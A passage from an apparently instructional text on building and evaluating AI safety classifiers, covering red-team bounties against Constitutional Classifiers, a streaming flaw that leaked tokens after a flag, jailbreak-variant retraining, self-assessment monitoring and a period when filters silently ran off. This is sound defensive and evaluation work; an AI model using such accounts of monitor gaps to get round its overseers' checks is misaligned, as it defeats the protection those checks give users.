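For instance, if the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, or a score of about 0.44. In a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, where the system ran alongside the live service for measurement, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges.

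The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions.

| System | Relative cost | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
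| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is by far the clearest result. The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% for the final system. The drop is smaller when compared with Anthropic's newer version of the old design, which refused 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

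The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious breach. At the old design's rate, they would be expected to find between three and four, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 serious breaches in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one, which is somewhat stronger evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps. But the tests also differed in the models being protected and in some of the questions. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found such methods against the two-classifier version, but needed considerable effort and automated tools.

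A company that rents its assistant can still check replies in two stages, although it can't use a probe. At the invented prices used earlier, its small trained classifier costs $0.00005 per reply and a prompted model costs $0.001. If the classifier sends 6% of replies on to the prompted model, the average cost is $0.00011 per reply, about a ninth of what it would cost to send every reply to the prompted model.

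## Testing the classifier on cases the generator did not write

Before the company relies on its health classifier, it needs to know how often the classifier will be wrong in use. Testing it on a few hundred held-back generated examples is easiest, since they already have labels, but this usually underestimates the error rate because the same model wrote both the test and the training set. If the generator never wrote a reply that approves a user's plan to skip a tablet, neither set contains one, and the score is the same whether or not the classifier can recognise such replies.

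A shared misreading of the policy has a similar effect. If the generator and the judge model both wrongly treated "Rest and drink plenty of water" as allowed, the test marks the classifier correct whenever it lets that advice through.

### Generated tests and human-labelled tests

Mazza and Levi tested their classifiers on both kinds of text. For each task, they generated a separate test set of 114 to 124 texts, using new sample texts and a new list of dimensions and values. A person checked every label. For health advice, the table compares each model's accuracy on this set with its accuracy on the 200 passages from the existing collection.

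| Model | Generated passages | Existing collection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 0.72 | 0.60 | 12 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 0.98 | 0.85 | 13 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 0.91 | 0.80 | 11 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 0.99 | 0.89 | 10 points |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 0.97 | 0.85 | 12 points |

The trained Qwen model made two or three mistakes on the 123 generated passages and about 30 on the 200 passages the generator did not write. A company that tested it only on the generated passages would expect about one error in 50 texts but get about one in seven.

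Most of the gap probably comes from the generated passages being easier, rather than from the classifier learning the generator's habits, because the untrained models lost about as much accuracy as the trained classifier. Waibl and colleagues also found generated texts easier in their comparison of moderation systems, though by much less. For 20 of 24 systems, the generated harmful prompts were easier to detect than the rest, by a median of 2.8 points.

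Training raised Qwen's accuracy by 26 points on the generated passages and by 25 points on the existing collection. For health advice, the generated test therefore reliably showed whether training helped, although it estimated the error rate poorly.

The generated test was less reliable for research plans. Training raised Qwen's accuracy by 58 points on generated plans but by only 42 on human-labelled ones. The trained model beat GPT-5-mini by 0.98 to 0.93 on the generated plans, but the two tied at 0.92 on the human-labelled plans. A company that relied on the generated test would have trained a classifier to gain an advantage over GPT-5-mini that did not hold on the human-labelled plans.

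The human-labelled scores are fairly rough because the test sets are small. For an accuracy of 85% on 200 texts, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05

The true accuracy on passages like the 200 in the test is probably between 80% and 90%. Halving this margin of 5 points would take four times as many texts, or 800. If half of the 200 texts are violating, the true-positive rate depends on only 100 texts, and its margin is about 7 points. These margins don't account for differences between the collection the test came from and the company's own replies. Mazza and Levi gave their generator 20 sample passages from that same collection, so their training examples may have suited the test better than usual.

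A test with human labels can still contain text that no person wrote, and it can still have shortcuts. The research-plan test began with 112 faulty plans from an existing source. All had the same fault, a missing closing tag, so a program that checked only for the tag would have caught them all. Mazza and Levi corrected the plans by restoring the tag, then used 30 as samples for the generator and the other 82 as correct plans in the test. They had a person introduce various faults to make 82 incorrect plans.

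### Keeping related examples together

A test can also leak, which means that the classifier saw texts very close to the test texts in training. Augmentation makes this likely. Suppose the company has six versions of each reply, including translations and paraphrases, and moves a random tenth of all the texts into the test set. The chance that the other five versions of a test text are all in the test set too is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Almost every test text would have another version in the training set, and the classifier could do well just by remembering it.

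*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a simple remedy, which is to keep all the texts that descend from one idea in the same part of the dataset. Astroware's software groups the original prompt with its allowed twin, every reworded or reformatted version, and all the translations, then assigns the whole group to training, evaluation or testing. It uses a fixed calculation to do this, so rebuilding the dataset from the same inputs gives the same split. Checking for duplicate texts wouldn't be enough, because a prompt and its Swahili translation share no words. Astroware put 97.5% of its texts into training and kept 21,710 for evaluation and 10,451 for the final test.

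Astroware includes the twins because a classifier could otherwise score well by recognising the topic. Splitting twins between the training and test sets could also lower the score. If "Stop the tablets for three days and see how you feel" is in the training set and its twin about how long the drug stays in the blood is in the test set, a classifier that has memorised the topic will wrongly flag the twin. In both cases the score partly reflects memorisation, so both twins should be in the same set.

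Grouping doesn't help with kinds of violation that the generator never wrote. The company can get some idea of how the classifier handles those by leaving a whole category out of the training data. For example, it could train a classifier without any examples of advice attributed to someone else, then test it on replies such as "Most doctors would tell you to halve it." If the classifier misses most of them, it will probably also miss kinds of violation that nobody thought to list.

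Developers can cause leakage without copying any text. Astroware ran its classifier on PolyGuardPrompts, a public test in 17 languages, after every major round of training and used the results to adjust the training data. This partly fitted the data to the test, which Astroware nevertheless calls genuinely unfamiliar. The data and the test also appear to share an English source, although Astroware says they don't. PolyGuardPrompts consists largely of translations from WildGuardMix, and *HaloGuard 1.0* lists 49,550 WildGuard prompts among the real messages that its generator imitated. The larger HaloGuard model scored an F1 of 88.0 on this test, against 87.1 for the best competitor, and a lead that small could easily come from this familiarity.

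The company can avoid the problem by keeping two human-labelled sets. It can use one as often as it likes during development and leave the other unused until it has to decide whether to launch.

### How Anthropic tested its classifiers in 2025

Anthropic tested two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, and the results of one don't apply to the other:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
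| Trained from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | About 183 active human testers | 5,681 automated attempts |
| Result | Nobody found a method that worked on all ten questions | More than 95% of attempts refused, compared with 14% without classifiers |
| Ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refused |

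For the prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single method of getting Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. It invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes like this one. It counted 183 of those invited as active because they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times.

A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from the answers of an unrestricted model. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the unrestricted model's average score. For most of the programme, testers learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

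The testers submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best tester answered six across all their reports. Anthropic also thinks many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because the grading couldn't always distinguish general knowledge from usable instructions.

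Anthropic estimated the figure of more than 3,000 hours of attacks from usage logs, calibrated with the hours some testers reported. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If the testers exaggerated their hours, the estimate is too high.

A much bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A system that refused everything would have passed the same test perfectly, so the result doesn't show that a usable classifier could do as well.

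Anthropic tried to fill this gap by replaying a random 10% of the testers' prompts. The prompts succeeded 14% of the time against ordinary Claude, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. An improved system covering the same subjects let even fewer through, and wrongly refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. These results are encouraging, but the testers had aimed their prompts at the prototype and might have found other ways past the improved system.

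One report at first seemed to answer all ten questions, but this was because the software around the classifier could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The health company should therefore test its complete system. Even if its classifier flagged "Stop the tablets" every time, a similar fault would still show the user the whole sentence.

For the later version, Anthropic generated attacks automatically, again aimed at ten questions. It kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from an unrestricted model, since a prompt that fails even there can't test a defence. The 5,681 attempts in the table used methods absent from the classifiers' training data.

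The classifiers clearly helped, but the evidence is less precise than the 5,681 attempts make it look, because they all concern the same ten questions and are closely related. Anthropic also chose its thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its wider collection, which may have included these attempts. The 2025 paper reports no test in which people attacked this version directly, though people later attacked its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++.

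### False positives depend on the subject

The increase of 0.38 percentage points comes from 5,000 random conversations on Claude's website and apps, so it corresponds to about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The increase in refusals was much larger for conversations about chemistry. Anthropic had a language model pick out 1,000 of these from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic.

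On the chemistry questions from MMLU and GPQA, where the false-positive rates were 1.5% and 26%, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifiers didn't understand difficult chemistry well enough and that better models will make fewer such mistakes. But it compared the classifiers at a setting where each caught only 20% of attacks, so the benefit may differ at the settings it would actually use.

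The health classifier's overall false-positive rate could hide a similar problem. If 5% of the assistant's replies are about medicines, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of those and 0.1% of everything else, the overall rate is only about 0.6%.

### How many flags are right

Rare violations remain a problem even at a low false-positive rate. Suppose a million messages contain 100 violations, and a classifier has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.38%. It correctly flags 95 messages. It also flags 0.38% of the other 999,900, or about 3,800. The share of flags that are right is:

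95 ÷ (95 + 3,800) ≈ 2.4%

The two rates are the ones Anthropic measured for its later version, but on very different texts, so this isn't a prediction for Claude. The result also depends heavily on how common violations are:

| Violations per million messages | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 3,796 | 20% |
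| 10,000 | 9,500 | 3,762 | 72% |

Whether 2.4% is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged message. If the application asks the assistant to write a new reply, 3,800 unnecessary rewrites in a million matter little. If a nurse has to spend a minute reading each flagged reply, the company pays for 65 hours of reading to find 95 violations. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

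Rates this low take a lot of testing to confirm. If the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false flags in *n* allowed texts is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 texts. The company therefore needs about 3,000 allowed texts with no false flags to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, or about 4,700 if one text is wrongly flagged. It needs about 30,000 with no false flags to establish a rate below 0.01%. The texts should be a random sample of real replies, since testing 3,000 replies about train times would not show how often the classifier wrongly flags replies about medicines.

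Missed violations are even harder to find in real traffic. In the example with 100 violations, the classifier misses five, and they are among the about 996,000 messages it didn't flag. Someone who read 10,000 of those at random would have roughly a 95% chance of finding none.

The company can instead get violating test replies by having its assistant answer real user questions without the instruction to avoid advice, then asking people who know the policy to label the replies. If a quarter contain advice, 800 replies will yield about 200 violations in the assistant's own style. The restricted assistant's violations will probably be subtler, because the instruction will have prevented the obvious ones. The company should therefore add any violations that users or staff notice after launch to the test set, and report the results for those separately.

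### HaloGuard's scores and the disputed labels

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports results on seven public collections of prompts labelled under other organisations' policies. The table compares the paper's two models with the best score among eight competing models on each collection.

| Benchmark | Best competitor, F1 | HaloGuard 0.8B, F1 | HaloGuard 4B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.0 | 83.7 | 87.4 |
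| Aegis | 91.4 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 89.2 |
| ToxicChat | 75.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 95.9 | 96.2 |

The two models average 90.9 and 92.1, and the best competitor averages 87.0. This is a good result for such small models, since some competitors are many times larger. But SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so a program that flagged everything would score 100 on both. The larger model's biggest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and Astroware's generator had imitated prompts from the training portions of both collections. This imitation can't be the whole explanation for the model's results, because it also leads by more than six points on OpenAI's collection, which isn't among the listed sources.

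Astroware argues that these scores understate its models' performance because many of the benchmark labels are wrong. It reviewed 1,420 disagreements and judged the label to be wrong in 731 (51.5%). Nearly all were apparent misses. Astroware judged 77% of the misses to be labelling errors, compared with 3% of the false positives. Counting those cases as correct reduces the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raises its F1 from 90.9 to 95.3.

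Some benchmark prompts are labelled as harmful even though few companies would want a classifier to block them. One is "Tell me a joke about men", and another asks for a plan for world domination.

However, the review was likely to favour the classifier, because Astroware decided which labels were wrong using the same policy the classifier had learned from. Astroware considers a request for 20 ways of saying "I hate you" a language exercise, but someone with a stricter policy might reasonably keep the label "harmful".

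The review also covered only the disagreements. If a benchmark wrongly labels a joke as harmful and the classifier flags it, the two agree and the case counts as a success, although it is a false positive under Astroware's policy. Nobody looked for such cases, so the corrections could raise the score but hardly lower it. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the corrected figures conservative because Astroware hadn't reviewed every failure, but reviewing only disagreements biases the figures upward.

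A company that disputes labels in its own test should also review a sample of the cases where the classifier and the label agreed. The reviewers shouldn't know the classifier's answer or the original label.

Astroware's tables give two pairs of error rates for the larger model, a 4.7% false-positive rate with a 7.7% miss rate and a 3.5% false-positive rate (also given in the abstract) with a 9.6% miss rate. The two pairs could come from different thresholds. But the discussion of other languages gives English rates of 2.4% and 2.3%, both much lower. Without an explanation for these differences, the larger model's error rates are uncertain.

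### A comparison by researchers who sell no classifier

For BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues tested systems from 17 developers. They have no guardrail product to sell, and a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute supported their work. Their main test of user prompts has 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. In most harmful categories, they wrote 30% of the prompts by hand, took 40% from existing datasets and generated the rest. Two of the researchers approved every prompt.

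Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a specialised safety classifier, did best on this test. It caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%, which isn't a statistically significant difference, but it took 0.72 seconds per prompt, compared with Qwen3Guard's 0.19.

A classifier that wrongly flags none of 300 prompts could still have a false positive rate of up to about 1%. The researchers ran the test five times, but reusing the same prompts doesn't narrow that range. They also deliberately left out borderline texts, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier handles near misses.

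The systems did much worse on harmless requests written in the form of an attack. Detectors built to catch attacks flagged a median of 50.4% of these, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models. The most extreme result came from Lakera Guard, a commercial product that caught 95.3% of attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. A program that flagged 82% of messages at random would catch about 82% of attacks, so a high true-positive rate means very little without the false-positive rate.

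Rankings can also change from one test to another. PolyGuard-Qwen had a slightly higher average than Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in Astroware's comparison but caught significantly fewer harmful prompts in BELLS-O. The health company can use such comparisons to shortlist ready-made systems. It would still have to test them on its own rule, since none of BELLS-O's 11 categories covers ordinary health advice.

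### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, users complained that harmless questions got them switched to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch the day after the launch but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had said fewer than 5% of sessions would be affected, but an immunologist set off the filters with standard cancer terminology.

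An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives some numbers. Its author sent the model 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

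One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions. The overall rate of 36% is consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5%, because half of the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, and most people use Claude for other things. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance.

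Many of these blocks probably weren't classifier errors, because Anthropic meant the launch filter to block almost all biology questions. Under that policy, blocking the giraffe question was correct, and the filter's mistakes were the four virology questions it let through. The users had good reason to be annoyed, but mainly with the policy rather than the classifier.

The complaints also provide little evidence about training on generated examples. Anthropic based the training data for the August update on a revised constitution, but it hasn't said how it made the data for the June version or how much of that data a language model wrote.

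Some blocks were caused by something other than the user's question. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Tests that send single questions in isolation can't detect these false positives. If the health assistant lets users upload their lab results, the company should test its classifier on whole conversations with such files attached, including ones where the user only asks for help with spelling.

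## Correcting the classifier after errors or a change of policy

Tests and complaints will reveal replies that the health classifier gets wrong. The company first has to find out what caused each error. Adding the reply to the training set with the right label may fix little beyond that reply, and it won't help if the policy is unclear or the threshold is wrong.

### Finding the cause of an error

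Suppose the threshold is 0.8. The classifier misses "In your place I'd give it another week," which scores 0.35, and wrongly flags "Metformin lowers blood sugar," which scores 0.86. Each error could have any of five causes:

| Cause | Sign for the missed reply | Sign for the wrongly flagged reply | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear policy | Staff disagree about whether it is advice | Staff disagree about whether the fact implies an instruction | Decide the case, reword the policy and relabel similar examples |
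| Missing kind of case | The training set has hardly any advice phrased as what the assistant would do | The training set has hardly any plain facts about medicines | Generate examples of that kind |
| Wrong labels | Similar training examples have the label "allowed" | Similar facts have the label "violating" | Correct them and check the rest of the batch |
| Shortcut | The score jumps when "In your place I'd" becomes "You should" | The score drops when "Metformin" becomes "Exercise" | Add examples in which the cue appears equally often under both labels |
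| Badly set threshold | It scores higher than nearly all allowed replies | It scores lower than nearly all violating replies | Choose a new threshold on fresh labelled replies |

Checking the policy first makes sense because the other checks depend on knowing the right label. Looking up the 20 most similar training examples then reveals missing kinds of example and wrong labels, and editing the reply one feature at a time reveals shortcuts the classifier has learned. Changing the threshold should come last because it affects every other reply. To catch the missed reply, the company would have to lower the threshold to about 0.3, which flagged 6% of allowed replies in the earlier example.

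An error can result from both a shortage of one kind of example and the classifier's reliance on a particular phrase. Suppose only two of the 500 violating examples say what the assistant would do "in your place", and "You should give it another week" scores 0.93. The classifier probably came to rely on "you should" because it saw so little advice without those words. The company could generate 20 violations that use "in your place", along with allowed replies that begin the same way, such as "In your place I'd be worried too."

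For the metformin reply, suppose the search finds nine plain facts about diabetes medicines, six of them marked "violating". The judge model probably misread the policy for that batch, so someone should reread everything in it. After either repair, the company should test the classifier on new replies of the same kind, since a correct answer on the original might only mean the classifier has memorised it.

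### Choosing which real messages to label

Users complain when a classifier blocks an answer, but few will complain when it lets through prohibited health advice they asked for. The company therefore needs to search its own traffic for violations the classifier missed, and reading replies at random is slow when violations are rare.

Active learning uses the current classifier to choose which messages people should label next. One common method, uncertainty sampling, picks the messages with scores closest to 0.5, such as the remark about waiting another week. Another method picks messages with high scores, which are either violations or false alarms.

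Neither method finds errors that the classifier is confident about. If a user plans to skip tonight's tablet and the assistant replies "Sounds like a sensible plan," the classifier might score the reply 0.02, and nobody would read it. Some of the messages that people read should therefore be chosen at random. Only this random sample shows how common violations are, because the other methods deliberately pick unusual messages.

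### OpenAI's moderation system

Markov and colleagues used all three kinds of selection in the system they described in 2022. They masked personal details in a large random sample of OpenAI's traffic and scored the messages with their latest classifier. They chose some messages at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5. To keep the largest sources from dominating, they weighted each group of messages by the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large got 10 times the weight.

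They compared this mixture with purely random selection. Both versions started from 6,000 labelled public texts and went through three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 real messages, had people label about 2,000 of them, and retrained the classifier. Around 40% of the messages chosen by active learning (about 800 per round) contained something unwanted, compared with 3.4% of the random ones (about 68). The classifier also improved more in every category with active learning. The experiment tested the mixture as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the high-scoring or the uncertain messages helped more.

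Where real examples were missing, the team generated them with GPT-3. For self-harm, they used a template that filled in random details such as the narrator, the type of text and a required word. They also told GPT-3 not to use the phrase "self-harm", which kept the classifier from learning to detect only that phrase. For categories that were still rare after several rounds of labelling, the team put real violations into the prompt and had people label the results.

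They also used synthetic texts to fix a shortcut in early versions of the classifier, which marked the words "black women" as hateful. The team wrote templates that applied the same insult either to a group of people, which is hateful, or to an object such as a black blanket, which is not, so neither the insult nor the word "black" predicted the label by itself.

The table shows the classifier's summary score on real traffic as the team added data. A perfect ranking scores 1.

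| Category | 90,000 public texts | With 69,000 synthetic texts added | With 60,000 real texts also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic texts helped a lot with hateful content, where they targeted a known weakness, but the score for graphic violence fell. Real texts improved all eight of the system's categories. A company that uses generated examples to repair one category should therefore check the others.

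Real messages can help even before anyone labels them. The team added a component that learned to tell public texts from OpenAI's traffic, and trained the rest of the model to make the two harder to distinguish. This encouraged the classifier to use features that both sources share. Using 100,000 unlabelled real messages in this way raised the self-harm score of the classifier trained on public data from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the team had labelled real messages, the same technique added only 0.011 and made the classifier slightly worse at detecting hateful content.

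To find wrong labels, the team split the training set in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the half it wasn't trained on. People then checked a random portion of the texts where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of these had the wrong label, people relabelled all the disputed texts. This also works on generated examples, but it won't catch a systematic mistake that appears in both halves, because both models will learn it.

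A program searched for overfitted phrases by removing words from texts that the classifier flagged until the score fell below 0.8, to find out which words the score depended on. On average, this cut a text from 722 characters to 16. It could expose phrases such as "all immigrants", which the classifier sometimes flagged by itself. Of the 21 training texts that contained this phrase, 17 were hateful.

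The team estimated that about 97% of the key words the program found were really unsafe. This is limited evidence, because the team checked the words against keyword lists and other companies' classifiers, which may rely on the same cues. The remaining 3% included punctuation marks and long passages that the model had apparently memorised. For the health classifier, the program might reduce "Metformin lowers blood sugar" to "Metformin", which would show that the classifier was relying on the drug's name. The program starts only from flagged texts, so it can't find phrases that wrongly lower a score, such as a disclaimer.

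People trying to break the classifier before each release found problems that the program had not resolved. For example, the classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets.

### Using the classifier's results to steer the generator

Instead of waiting for people to find weaknesses, a developer can use the partly trained classifier to decide what the generator should write next. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ProGen*, added this step to their earlier ZeroGen method. Each round has four steps:

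1. The generator writes 1,000 labelled texts.
2. A small classifier trains on everything written so far.
3. A program estimates how much each training text helps the classifier and selects the 50 most helpful from a sample.
4. A few of these go into the generator's next prompt as examples.

The estimate, called an influence function, is:

influence of text *z* = −∇*L*′(validation set)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

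Here ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the text changes the classifier's weights, and *H* corrects for how sharply the loss curves. The result predicts how the loss on a separate validation set would change if *z* counted for more in training, so the most helpful texts have the most negative values. Because the validation set is also generated and contains wrong labels, the loss *L*′ has a fixed upper limit, which keeps a few mislabelled texts from dominating the result.

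After 100 rounds of ProGen, a classifier with 66 million weights averaged 86.5% accuracy on five collections of reviews, compared with 82.9% for ZeroGen. ProGen did about as well with 1,000 texts as ZeroGen did with 100,000. But much of the gain came from having any examples in the prompt, since randomly chosen generated examples achieved about 70% of the improvement on the three collections where the team tested this.

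The feedback makes the generated texts less varied, because the generator imitates the examples, so Ye and colleagues used it only half the time. They also warn that the process can fail if the first texts are poor. With the health rule, a generator that treats "Rest and drink plenty of water" as allowed would put that mistake into the validation set too, and the program would then favour texts that repeat it. A validation set labelled by staff would avoid this.

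In preliminary tests, Anthropic reduced false positives by adding allowed categories to the policy for content that an earlier classifier had flagged too often. Suppose the health company reads 60 false positives and finds that 25 of them explain how two medicines interact. It could add "explaining how medicines interact" as an allowed category, generate examples and retrain the classifier.

Lawyers can read and dispute the new category, which is an advantage over ProGen. But the generator may interpret the category too broadly and write "These two interact, so skip the ibuprofen tonight" as an allowed example. The company should therefore measure missed violations again after each addition, especially for advice about combining medicines.

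### Turning one failure into many examples

A missed violation can also be used to generate new training examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six types of attack that get chatbots to answer harmful requests. They gave a language model one successful attack of each type and had it write up to 1,000 variants, each aimed at a different harmful request. They then retrained an input classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, on the variants and on harmless messages.

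After the repair, the success rate of attacks of the same types fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions that the team had kept out of training, it fell by a factor of more than 15. The team reset the threshold so that the classifier would block about as many messages as before, and refusals of ordinary messages rose only slightly. Part of this result may come from the retraining itself, since Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen harmless messages from that collection.

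When the team trained on copies of the original attacks instead of variants, about 12% of attacks across both tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants reduced the attacks' success rate by about 40%, although the improvement wasn't steady from one model to the next.

These tests used altered attacks chosen in advance. A determined attacker could keep looking for new weaknesses in the repaired classifier, so the factor of 15 probably overstates the protection against such attackers. The method also needs somebody to notice the first failure. Peng and colleagues consider it unsuitable as the only defence where a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

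This approach suits most of the health rule better, since nobody is likely to attack the classifier and many violations are minor. The company could take the reply that approved a plan to skip a tablet and generate other replies that approve users' decisions about their medicines. It would also need similar replies that the rule allows, such as "Sounds like a sensible plan" after a user says they will take an earlier train. Advice to stop insulin could do serious harm the first time, so the company shouldn't wait for a failure before adding examples of it.

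Three of the researchers, Peng, Sharma and Perez, later worked on Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic still looks for failures after launch. Its plan for the safeguards on its more capable models combines classifiers that act during a conversation with monitoring afterwards, and it has opened a programme through which security researchers can report ways around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes continuous attack tests that supply Astroware with new examples.

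### Finding errors nobody anticipated

All these repairs start from an error somebody has noticed. To find more errors, a company needs a second way of checking messages that doesn't depend on the classifier's score. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude responds, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking it to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused it, and gives a one-sentence reason.

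This takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the system still has the results in memory. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 puts the increase at under 2% in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't count harm that both models missed. A 1% false-positive rate would mean 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, which is far too many for automatic blocking but may be workable if reviewers start with the most urgent cases.

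Anthropic also tested whether self-assessment could detect kinds of harm absent from its training examples. When it left out all the examples of cyberattacks or of fraud, detection of the missing kind hardly fell, 凤凰网 reports. Larger models did much better. At the same false-positive rate, the smallest of four models detected about 16% of violations and the largest 96%.

The system has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. In one case, it flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. Anthropic has also used it to improve its other classifiers. When used to block attacks as they happened, the system reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* confirms that the system only monitors conversations, while other safeguards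 do the blocking.

The health company could ask its assistant after each reply whether it had just told the user what to do about their health. Suppose 100 of 10,000 daily replies break the rule and the trained classifier misses 30 of them. If the self-assessment performed as well as Anthropic's, it would flag about 23 of the 30, along with about 99 allowed replies. A reviewer would find about 23 missed violations by reading these 122 replies, but fewer than one, on average, by reading 122 replies chosen at random from those the classifier allowed. The real result would probably be worse, because the assistant may not report advice that seems harmless, such as to rest and drink fluids.

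Unusual messages can also be useful training examples. The security company Sophos (2025) used anomaly detection, which picks out items unlike the rest, on about 50 million computer commands a day. The method was more useful for finding rare harmless commands than the malicious ones the company had hoped to find. An OpenAI model labelled the harmless commands, and adding them to the training data significantly reduced false positives. Commands are very different from chat, but a health assistant's rare replies, such as explanations of an uncommon disease, could fill similar gaps in a chat classifier's training data.

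Some errors occur because the classifier isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting had switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged messages, so the problem did not show up in the logs. The health company can guard against this by regularly sending a known violation through each of its apps and checking that the classifier stops it.

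### Changing the policy

A classifier can also become wrong overnight because the company changes its mind. Suppose the lawyers decide that the assistant may give everyday advice about rest, fluids and sleep. A policy-reading classifier could apply the new wording immediately, but the trained classifier needs a revised training set:

| Old examples | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only about rest, fluids or sleep | Relabel as allowed | "Rest and drink plenty of water." |
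| Such advice combined with other advice | Keep as violating | "Rest, and stop the tablets." |
| Allowed twins of relabelled replies | Keep, but write new pairs | "Flu can cause dehydration." |
| Everything else | Keep | "Give your daughter half a tablet." |

The new pairs are necessary because the old ones no longer mark the boundary. "Rest and drink plenty of water" and the fact about dehydration are now both allowed. The classifier needs to be trained on pairs such as "Drink plenty of water" and "Drink plenty of water instead of taking the tablets."

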